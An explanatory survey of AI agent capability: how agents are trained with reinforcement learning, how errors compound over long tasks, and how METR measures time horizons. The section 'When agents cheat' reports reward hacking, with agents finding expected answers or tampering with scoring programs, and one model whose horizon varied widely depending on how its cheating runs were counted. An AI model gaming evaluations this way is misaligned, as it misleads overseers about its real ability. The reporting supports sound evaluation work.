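A harness is limited by the model's abilities, so developers also train models inside the loop. The training program gives the model a task in an isolated computer environment, runs the loop to the end and scores the result, for instance by running tests. It then applies a method such as GRPO, treating the whole run as one attempt. The tool results are part of the context, but the program adjusts only the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote.

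Attempts at agent tasks take much longer than attempts at mathematics problems. If a run makes 200 tool calls and each takes 10 seconds, the tool calls alone take about 33 minutes. GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so it can't score any of them until the slowest has finished. Z.ai deals with part of this delay by generating attempts on one set of machines while another updates the model.

A single reward for the outcome is crude, and that also matters more in a run of that length. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) points out that such rewards become rarer and noisier as runs grow to hundreds of tool calls, and that one late mistake can count against many useful actions.

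The model also usually fails at long tasks at first, so many groups of attempts contain no success and it learns nothing from them. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes how this can become a cycle in which rare rewards give poor updates, which lead to poor attempts that earn even fewer rewards.

Training can also collapse. *RAGEN* (2025) trained agents on simple games, including the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and found a failure it called the "echo trap". The agents' reasoning was varied at first, but they settled on a few phrasings that had earned rewards early on. The attempts in a group then differed too little for a useful comparison. Training was more stable when it kept only the tasks on which attempts had very different results. The models were small by current standards, so the study doesn't show how often leading developers run into this failure.

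Most of the proposed remedies estimate which actions mattered. One method, GiGPO, finds states that several attempts reached and compares what each attempt did next. If four attempts opened the same file and only the two that then ran the tests succeeded, the program can reward running the tests at that point. *TRACE* estimates the contribution of each turn and rewards it separately. Tao and colleagues report faster learning on long search tasks than with outcome rewards, and an improvement that carried over to searching the open web.

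Like the process reward models that DeepSeek abandoned, these methods can estimate a step's value wrongly, and the agent may learn to exploit the error. Researchers also have a limited understanding of what the training improves, because most evaluations still check only whether the agent completed the task, according to *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026).

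### How errors compound

Long tasks are hard because there are more chances to fail. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. To find the number of steps it can complete with success rate s, set pⁿ = s and take logarithms:

n = ln s / ln p

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, the number of steps n that it has a 50% chance of completing without error is ln 0.5 / ln 0.99, or about 69. At 99.5% accuracy, n is about 138. When the error rate per step, e, is small, ln(1 − e) is close to −e, so n is about 0.69 / e. Halving the error rate therefore roughly doubles the length of task the agent can complete with the same chance of success.

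| Accuracy per step | Steps at a 50% success rate | Steps at an 80% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that benchmarks of short tasks can hide progress. A rise in accuracy per step from 99% to 99.5% looks trivial on a test of single steps, but it lets the agent handle tasks twice as long. By the same arithmetic, task length can keep growing exponentially even as the gains in accuracy per step shrink.

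The formula assumes that accuracy stays the same throughout a task, but Sinha and colleagues found that it often doesn't. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but when they answered without reasoning, even the best of the Qwen and Gemma models tested had less than a 50% chance of getting 15 turns in a row right.

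One cause of the falling accuracy was the models' own mistakes. When the researchers put wrong answers into the record of earlier turns, later accuracy fell, and more wrong answers made it fall further. Larger models handled a long history better but were still affected by the errors in it. Qwen models that reasoned before each answer were not affected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. They didn't look back at their earlier answers, which may explain this.

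Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add even four numbers from the list, while R1 managed over 100. GPT-5, the best model tested in 2025, reached 2,176. Adding numbers is much simpler than real work, so these figures compare models on one narrow skill and don't predict the length of job an agent can do.

### Does the failure rate stay constant?

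Real tasks don't divide neatly into equal steps, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured task length by the time a person would need. He proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of that time. Its chance of success then halves each time the task grows by a fixed length. An agent with a 50% chance on a two-hour task has a 25% chance on a four-hour task, because it has to get through two two-hour stretches in a row.

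Under this model, the longest task an agent completes 80% of the time should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 times as long as the longest it completes half the time. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. By the same formula, the task length for 99% success is about a seventieth of the length for 50%.

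Its weak point is that it doesn't account for agents noticing and repairing their mistakes, as the agent did in the clinic example. If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but catches and fixes nine out of ten, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and it has a 50% chance of finishing 693 steps instead of 69. The Bun port depended on this kind of correction. It took 6,502 commits (saved sets of changes), and if each had a 99.9% chance of being right, with no later repair, the chance of all of them being right would have been about one in 670.

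People seem to recover well from mistakes. In METR's data, they succeeded on about 50% of tasks of an hour and a half. If their failure rate had stayed constant over time, they would have succeeded on 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%.

In February 2026, Ord changed his mind about agents. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a new analysis of METR's data that used a curve that allows the failure rate to change. For every agent, the best-fitting curve had a failure rate that fell as the task went on, though less than it did for people. If this is right, agents do better on very long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict, and worse on short ones.

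That conclusion is now in doubt too. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of failing each hour on half the tasks and a 5% chance on the other half. In the first hour, 27.5% of runs fail, but only 20.5% of the remaining runs fail in the second. The overall failure rate falls because runs on hard tasks tend to fail sooner, leaving a larger share of runs on easy tasks, even though the rate for each task stays constant.

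Repeated runs of the same task can show whether some tasks are consistently harder than others. Zhao used them to reanalyse METR's data and found no model with a clearly falling failure rate. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the rate seemed to rise. In the newer data, this result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks whose human completion times METR had measured rather than estimated. The analysis also relies on assumptions the data can't confirm, such as that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every task length.

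Even a rising rate could occur either because errors build up during a task or because longer tasks are harder for agents than expected from the time humans take to do them. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to run agents repeatedly on shorter and longer versions of the same task.

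## How long a task can an agent finish, and how is that measured?

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring how big a job an agent can take on by the time a skilled person needs for the same work, which is a more familiar unit than a benchmark score. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. The paper came from METR, which has since added many newer models to its chart. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had one of about 12 hours.

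### From timed people to a single number

METR arrives at the number in four steps:

1. It collects tasks that a program can score. The suite it used for most of 2026, called Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 of them, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from looking up a fact to jobs that take a person more than a day.
2. It pays skilled people to attempt the tasks against the clock, usually about four attempts per task. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times.
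3. It runs each agent six times on every task, with a limit on tokens and time. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated.
4. It fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time, and reads off where the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

The geometric mean of three times is the cube root of their product. If three people finish a task in one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours. The ordinary average is 2 hours 20 minutes, because it gives more weight to the slowest person's time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people who are timed have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents.

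The curve in step 4 is a logistic curve:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the agent's chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human. A larger α means a more capable agent, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of success, so an 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1. Each doubling of the task's length divides the odds by the same number.

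Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours. The odds are 1 to 1 at 12 hours and 4 to 1 at 1.5 hours. Three doublings separate the two lengths, so each doubling divides the odds by the cube root of 4, about 1.59. The rest of the curve follows:

| Human time | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5.2 to 1 | 84% |
| 1.5 hours | 4 to 1 | 80% |
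| 12 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 24 hours | 0.63 to 1 | 39% |
| 48 hours | 0.40 to 1 | 28% |

The agent's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no sharp drop at 12 hours. It fails about one in six one-hour tasks and completes more than a quarter of two-day tasks.

### What a 12-hour horizon does not mean

The horizon is neither how long an agent can run by itself nor how long it takes to finish a task. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look fewer things up.

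A 12-hour horizon also doesn't apply to all work that takes 12 hours. METR found that horizons grew exponentially at similar rates in other fields, but their lengths differed greatly. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. In some fields the method doesn't work. When METR tried it on questions about videos, the time people needed poorly predicted whether a model would succeed, so a horizon in hours meant little.

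Even in software, METR compares agents with contractors who are new to the project, as a freelancer or new hire would be. Someone who already knows the code can be much faster. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives an estimate of up to ten times faster.

METR doesn't count a long list of short jobs as a long task. It treats 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each do one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier faults can understand.

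An agent's success also varies widely among tasks near its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original suite. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the model again therefore helps on only some of the tasks it fails.

### The series since GPT-4

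METR has changed its measurement method twice. In January 2026 it replaced the original task suite with Time Horizon 1.1, which added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. In March it corrected a mistake in regularization, a penalty used in fitting the curve to prevent extreme estimates. The table lists the versions separately, and a dash means only that the table gives no value for that version.

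| Model | Released | Original suite | New suite, before the March 2026 correction | New suite, after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | – | 3.5 min | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 min | 60 min | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 32 min | – | – |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1 h 50 min | – | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 3 h 34 min | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | – | 5 h 20 min | – |
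| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | about 14.5 h | about 12 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | – | – | at least 16 h |

GPT-5's measured horizon rose by 56% in January because the test suite changed, not the model. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before and found that the new values generally lay within the old margins of error. This is reassuring about the method, but it also shows how wide those margins were. Anyone who compares one model's value from the old suite with the next model's value from the new suite will mistake part of the effect of changing the test for progress.

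From GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, the horizon grew at least 270-fold in about three years. That is eight doublings, or one every four and a half months. Formal estimates of the doubling time depend on where the trend line starts:

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| METR's original estimate, from 2019 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| METR, January 2026, models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
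| METR, January 2026, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| After the March correction, models since 2023 | 129 days | 7.1-fold |
| Reported for METR's November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an independent guide to the chart, gives the 129-day figure a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days, which corresponds to growth of between 5-fold and 11-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The estimates all show faster growth since 2023 than the seven-month rule implied, but they differ too much to show whether growth sped up again after that.

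METR draws an exponential trend because an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date. METR has seen no sign of slowing, so it has not used an S-shaped curve. The lower half of such a curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data would greatly change the predicted ceiling.

### Running out of hard tasks

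To find the length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the agent often fails. By spring 2026 it was short of them. The longest tasks in the suite take people about 30 hours, and there are far fewer long tasks than short ones. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Lee (2026) had warned a month earlier, in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, that the chart might soon be obsolete.

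Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR more often has to guess how long humans take on long tasks than measure it. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top is more than 12 times the bottom, or 3.6 doublings, which is about 15 months of progress at one doubling every 129 days. The chart therefore could not reliably separate Opus 4.6 from a model a few months older or newer.

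Cotra changed her mind because of the 12-hour figure, though she did not take it literally. In January she had forecast that the best model at the end of 2026 would reach 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would exceed roughly 15 hours. Opus 4.6 came close to that lower bound in February.

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluated public models on abilities that matter for speeding up AI research, and concluded that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage by *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR added tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones. Some abilities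 continued to improve exponentially, but the models were weaker on tasks that require judgement than on coding.

Adding longer tasks addresses the shortage directly. If an agent completes 60% of 24-hour tasks and 40% of 96-hour tasks, the logistic curve crosses 50% at 48 hours, between two lengths METR has tested. Without the 96-hour tasks, METR would have to extend the curve beyond its data, and a small error in the slope could change the estimate by days.

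Human times are harder to measure for longer tasks. Four attempts at a 100-hour task would take 400 hours of skilled work, or ten working weeks, and some of the attempts would fail. METR can estimate the times instead, but errors in the estimates cause errors in the horizon. If METR estimates 100 hours for tasks that actually take people 50, a horizon that depends on those tasks is twice as long as it should be. These errors can also distort the trend, because older models' horizons depend on short tasks that people actually completed, while the newest models' horizons depend on the long ones.

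Some people have estimated the newest models' horizons indirectly, from indexes of general capability. According to Naam, among the models METR had tested, the 80% horizon doubled with each increase of about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, used a similar internal Anthropic index to estimate that the strongest available models could do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. These figures are extrapolations that assume the same relationship holds at longer horizons, where METR's older suite had almost no tasks to check it.

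### Is every tenfold increase worth the same?

On METR's chart, going from 3 minutes to 30 looks the same as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, found that the first step is much easier when they reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on all 228 tasks (*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 2026).

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and used item-response theory, the statistical method behind many standardized exams, to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty together from which models solved which tasks. Estimated difficulty rose fairly steadily with human time except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was almost flat. A 25-minute task was hardly harder for the models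 than a 3-minute one, so a small gain in ability could take a model from finishing 2-minute tasks to finishing 30-minute ones.

They tested their curves by fitting them to four fifths of the task families and predicting the results on the remaining fifth, repeating until every family had been left out once. Their predictions were more accurate than those from METR's type of curve on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from models from the GPT-4 period with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the two types of curve were nearly the same.

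The correction therefore changes little for the models of 2026, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted estimated ability without converting it into human time and rescaled it to fit METR's chart, the points almost matched METR's. Because METR's straight line smooths over the flat band, its chart is a good record of how the models' abilities compare, even where its values in minutes are wrong.

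Difficulty may not keep rising steadily with the time a task takes a human once tasks run beyond 30 hours. If it flattens again, because a 200-hour job is mostly more of the same work as a 50-hour one, time horizons will jump without much gain in ability. Horizons will stall even as models keep improving if difficulty instead rises more steeply. The task suite METR used before November could not show which of these will happen.

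### When agents cheat

Reward hacking happens in evaluations too, for instance when an agent finds the expected answer or tampers with the scoring program. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, and several people then decide whether to change the score. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes illegitimate.

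Cheating on long tasks can greatly increase the measured horizon because the curve is so shallow. In the worked example, raising the success rate on 12-hour tasks from 50% to 60%, with the slope unchanged, moves the horizon from 12 hours to 22.

The worst case so far is GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR evaluated in June 2026. Its 50% horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the runs in which it cheated. METR did not consider the result robust.

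No way of counting cheating runs is clearly right. Counting them as failures shows how often the agent will deliver honest work, but it can understate the agent's ability, since the agent might have been able to do the task properly and taken the shortcut because it was there. Leaving the runs out assumes that the agent would have done as well on them as on the others, although agents may cheat most on tasks they can't solve. Counting them as successes measures how well the agent gets a passing score, which is of little use to anyone who needs the work done. METR can reduce the problem by finding and closing loopholes in its tasks, but more capable agents are better at finding them.

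### Tidy tasks and small human samples

A task that a program can score has to be clear and self-contained, and most work is neither. Nathan Witkin makes this objection in *Against the METR graph*, a January 2026 essay in Transformer, and points out that no model scored above 30% on the messiest half of METR's tasks. That figure predates Opus 4.6 and all later models, so it is weak evidence of how well today's agents handle such tasks, but the objection doesn't depend on it.

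METR accepts most of this criticism. On its own page, it describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real work and reports that agents do worse on messy tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score. METR defends the trend by arguing that if messiness shortens every model's horizon by the same factor, the doubling time stays the same. The similar growth rates it found in other fields give this some support. But reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, so there is good reason to expect faster progress on METR's kind of task than on messy work. The open-ended tasks in the November update begin to test this. Matt Putz of METR expects it to remain difficult to establish trends for work that is hard to check.

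The human times are also uncertain. For 29% of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, METR had no valid measured time and used an expert's estimate. The other tasks had only about four attempts each. If individual times typically differ from the average by a factor of two, the average of four successful attempts will typically be off by a factor of about 1.4. These errors matter a lot for a single task but partly cancel out over a hundred tasks.

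Errors in the task times don't cancel if they all run in the same direction. METR thinks its times are probably too long for people who know the job, because its contractors started without any background. Leaving out failed attempts may make the times too short, since the people who struggled most are missing from the average. If every task really took half as long as METR believes, all the horizons would halve, but the doubling time would stay the same. The trend is therefore more trustworthy than any single horizon, provided the errors on long tasks are proportionally similar to those on short ones.

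### Half the time is not very often

A 50% success rate can be enough for some users and too low for others, according to one argument in the discussion around *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a newsletter article by Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI. A programmer who reviews every result can keep the good ones and discard the rest, but a company that sends the agent's output straight to customers needs a success rate somewhere between 95% and 99.9%.

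METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are much shorter. *tdko's Shortform*, a series of notes on LessWrong, collects the figures for o3 and GPT-5 (tdo, 2025). The Mythos Preview figure comes from Naam.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% divided by 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
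| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | about 4 h | at most 0.25 |

Ord's model, which assumes a constant failure rate, would give a ratio of 0.32. All four ratios are lower, so success falls more gradually with task length than that model predicts. Zhao showed that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce this pattern, and Nguyen and Fithian found direct evidence for such a mixture. When a model attempted a task several times, it succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of cases. If each attempt were independent, METR's type of curve would predict about 60%.

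The 50% and 80% horizons follow similar trends in METR's data, which suggests that the gap between them is not changing much. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon fell from 0.25 to 0.18 over three models in 2025, but given the uncertainty in each value, that fall is too small to be evidence of a widening gap.

Data of this kind rarely settle which curve is right. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared METR's logistic curve with one that assumes exponential decay, using models' results on a well-known set of mathematical programming problems. The two curves agreed closely on the ranking of the models and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. They part company at high success rates. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, they imply:

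| Success rate | Logistic curve with an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.5 hours | 3.9 hours |
| 95% | 8.7 minutes | 53 minutes |
| 99% | 44 seconds | 10 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1.4 seconds | 1 minute |

The bottom rows depend more on the formulas than on how any real agent performs. But on either curve, an agent that can finish a day-and-a-half task half the time can be trusted unsupervised only with very short jobs. METR does not publish 99% horizons. It would need many more tasks, most of them very short and hard to time accurately. A few broken tasks could also ruin the estimate, since an agent can't reach 99% if one task in 50 is impossible to pass. METR expects the true 99% horizon to follow a similar trend to the other two. If it does, the reliable horizon is growing about as fast as the headline number, but from a far lower starting point.

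## Has progress come from many small gains or from a few breakthroughs?

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, took an incremental view in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, saying that data, hardware, software and algorithms all have to improve together and that none of them matters much more than the others. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, called the results of OpenAI's o3 reasoning model a "genuine breakthrough" in December 2024, after it scored 76% on the first version of the puzzles, compared with 5% for GPT-4o. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Dario Amodei of Anthropic described both a steady stream of large and small improvements and an occasional new kind of training, most recently reinforcement learning for reasoning.

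The closest thing to an official view is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the report finds that improvements come increasingly from post-training. An October 2025 update to the previous edition attributed progress more to new training techniques and extra computation at answer time than to larger models. These findings help locate the source of the gains, but post-training could include a single large advance or many small ones.

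If a breakthrough caused a jump above the trend, removing it should eliminate most of the gain, whereas removing any one improvement should make little difference if progress is incremental.

### Eighty-two records in the NanoGPT speedrun

Outsiders can't analyze commercial models in this way, but a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun provides a complete history of improvements on a small scale. Contestants race to train a language model of 124 million parameters, about the size of the smallest GPT-2 from 2019, to a set level of accuracy at predicting text. Everyone uses the same text and eight Nvidia chips but can change nearly everything else. METR (2026) counted 82 records between May 2024 and April 2026, which cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, a 33-fold speedup.

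Jordan (2024), in *Modded-NanoGPT*, lists the early records with the change behind each. These were the five largest steps:

| Record | Main change | Minutes before | Minutes after | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Tuned learning rate, new encoding of word positions | 45 | 31.4 | 1.43× |
| 3 | Muon optimizer | 31.4 | 24.9 | 1.26× |
| 5 | Four small changes to the network | 22.3 | 15.2 | 1.47× |
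| 9 | Extra connections between layers, two training tweaks | 10.8 | 8.2 | 1.32× |
| 12 | New software for processing long stretches of text | 7.2 | 5.0 | 1.43× |

Speedups multiply, so these five made training about 5 times as fast, and the other 76 improvements made it another 6.6 times as fast. Without the largest step, training would still be about 22 times as fast, assuming the later steps would have worked as well without it. After record 19, no single change cut the time by more than 8%, but all the changes together cut it by 57%. METR estimates that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work throughout that period.

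In an earlier analysis, METR (2026) graded the first 77 records by how original the idea was. It gave Muon, a new rule for turning training errors into parameter changes, the top grade of "breakthrough" because other developers adopted it, including for Kimi K2. But changes graded shallow or moderate produced a 21-fold speedup of the 31-fold total, so all the deeper ideas together contributed a factor of only about 1.5. The grades are one researcher's judgement, made with help from Claude Code.

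The speedrun is good evidence that small gains can add up to a large one, but its rules favour that result. Contestants can't use better text or a much larger model, and they started with a transformer, so the contest could not have measured the gain from inventing it. Many early records also used techniques that researchers had already published. METR estimates that the contestants' labour cost about $200 for each 1% gain in that period, compared with $2,500 later, but the lower figure leaves out the cost of discovering those techniques. A small gain in the speedrun may therefore depend on a much larger advance made elsewhere.

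### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) follows the leading commercial models. It combines 37 benchmarks, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Epoch AI estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, using a curve of this form:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Few benchmarks suit both GPT-4 and a model from 2026, but Epoch AI can compare the two because models released in between share some benchmarks with each.

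The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other score follows from those two. The table adds three scores from Epoch AI's data pages:

| Model | Released | ECI | Points per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | 3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 27 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 11 |
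| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

The rise to o1 stands out, and progress afterwards stayed well above the old rate. But the rates depend on which models are in the table. The time between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 is also short, so an error of two points in either score would change the rate of 27 by more than four.

The lead on the index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, about once every seven weeks, so no company had a discovery that kept it ahead for long. This is consistent with many small gains, but also with a breakthrough that rivals soon copied, as DeepSeek did with o1 in about four months.

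### How a fixed test can make steady progress look like a leap

Single benchmarks show more dramatic gains than the index. The best score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest problems, was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Epoch AI corrected the problem set in between, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but the rise is far too large for the corrections to explain.

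ARC-AGI-2, the second version of Chollet's puzzles, shows how such a rise can happen without a leap in ability. In ARC Prize's tests, o3 at medium effort scored about 3% in April 2025, Grok 4 scored 16% in July and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54% in December. The first gain is 13 percentage points and the second is 38, so progress seems to have sped up sharply in the second half of the year.

| Model | Score | Odds of solving a puzzle |
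|---|---|---|
| o3 | 3% | 0.03 to 1 |
| Grok 4 | 16% | 0.19 to 1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 54% | 1.17 to 1 |

The two steps are equal when measured in odds, at about sixfold each. In the ECI formula, a fixed gain in ability multiplies the odds by a fixed amount. Scores therefore rise slowly while a test is much too hard, quickly when its difficulty matches the models' ability, and slowly again near 100%. A benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard exaggerates this effect, because models become able to answer them all at nearly the same time.

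If the odds of a correct answer rose sixfold every four months, roughly the pace on ARC-AGI-2, scores would go from 5% to about 97% in 14 months. The two FrontierMath scores are consistent with steady progress at that pace, but they can't rule out a leap because they cover only the beginning and end of the period.

### Why a smooth curve doesn't settle it

An index removes this distortion, but a smooth index doesn't prove that progress was incremental. Suppose three unrelated methods arrive a year apart. Each adds little at first, then improves capability quickly and levels off after contributing ten points:

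| Year | Method A | Method B | Method C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 2.0 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 15 |
| 2.5 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 20 |
| 3.0 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 25 |

The total rises by exactly five points every half-year, although each method on its own would look like a breakthrough. Without method B, progress would have stopped at ten points until method C arrived. The line stays straight only if new methods arrive on time, and the line doesn't show whether the next one will.

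The argument applies in the other direction too. A bend in the curve could come from several small improvements that happened to arrive together.

### Did reasoning models break the trend?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for such a bend in four measures:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index of mathematics benchmarks, including FrontierMath
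- an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine learning tasks

The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a single straight line. Another used two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, and a third was a line that could change slope at dates chosen by the fitting software. The other five bent upwards, each more sharply than the last, ending with a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

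A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, so the researchers tested the curves on data they had held back. For the ECI, they fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and used it to predict the scores of later ones. They then added one more model, fitted each curve again and repeated the test until the data ran out. They judged the curves mainly by their error over the next six months. The broad conclusions stayed the same across four ways of preparing the data, which included using only models that set records and using only the main numbered releases of three companies.

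On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions overall. On these measures, reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best, and there was no sign of acceleration.

This is the strongest statistical evidence for a breakthrough, though it doesn't establish whether progress sped up suddenly or gradually. On any one measure, several of the upward-bending curves, which describe gradual acceleration, predicted about as well as the two lines. To see which curves were close to the best, the researchers checked whether the ranking changed when they left out one model or a block of data at a time. Epoch AI describes this technique as approximate, not a formal test.

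The WeirdML result may mean the acceleration was narrow. That benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have done little reinforcement learning under those conditions. The three measures that accelerated focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where automatic checks are easy to write. But WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the study could easily have missed a change there.

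### One change or several?

Even if the jump is real, the label "reasoning models" covers more than one change. Epoch AI notes that developers began to use written reasoning, more reinforcement learning and more computation at answer time within the same few months. Its two lines separate the models that had this combination from those that didn't, so they can't show which of the changes caused any jump.

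Reasoning models were built mostly from older parts. Chain-of-thought prompting dates from 2022, OpenAI had published the reinforcement learning method PPO in 2017, and programmers had used automatic tests for decades. Base models had also improved, and the parts seem to have depended on one another. Longer thinking did little for the original GPT-4, and reinforcement learning did little for DeepSeek's smaller models, though it worked well for the larger R1-Zero.

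Removing either reinforcement learning or the strong base model would eliminate most of R1-Zero's gain, so the credit can't be divided between them. This also counts against treating reasoning as just another small gain. A result can build on old ideas without being incremental, as the transformer did with attention, a mechanism researchers had been adding to translation software since 2014.

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the move to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite that estimate and add that these gains came with much higher costs at answer time. They also cite 4.1-fold annual growth in the training compute of notable models. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months.

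An advance equal to 20 months of growth is too large to call incremental. If a combination can count as the "single identifiable change" that the definition requires, o1 was a breakthrough, at least in mathematics and programming. Later progress looks more incremental, since developers have mostly extended and refined the same combination.

### A few changes that pay off at scale

The years before o1 provide a longer record on this question. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that developers in 2023 needed 22,000 times less training compute to reach a given level of performance than they would have needed with the methods of 2012. That gain could have come from hundreds of small inventions.

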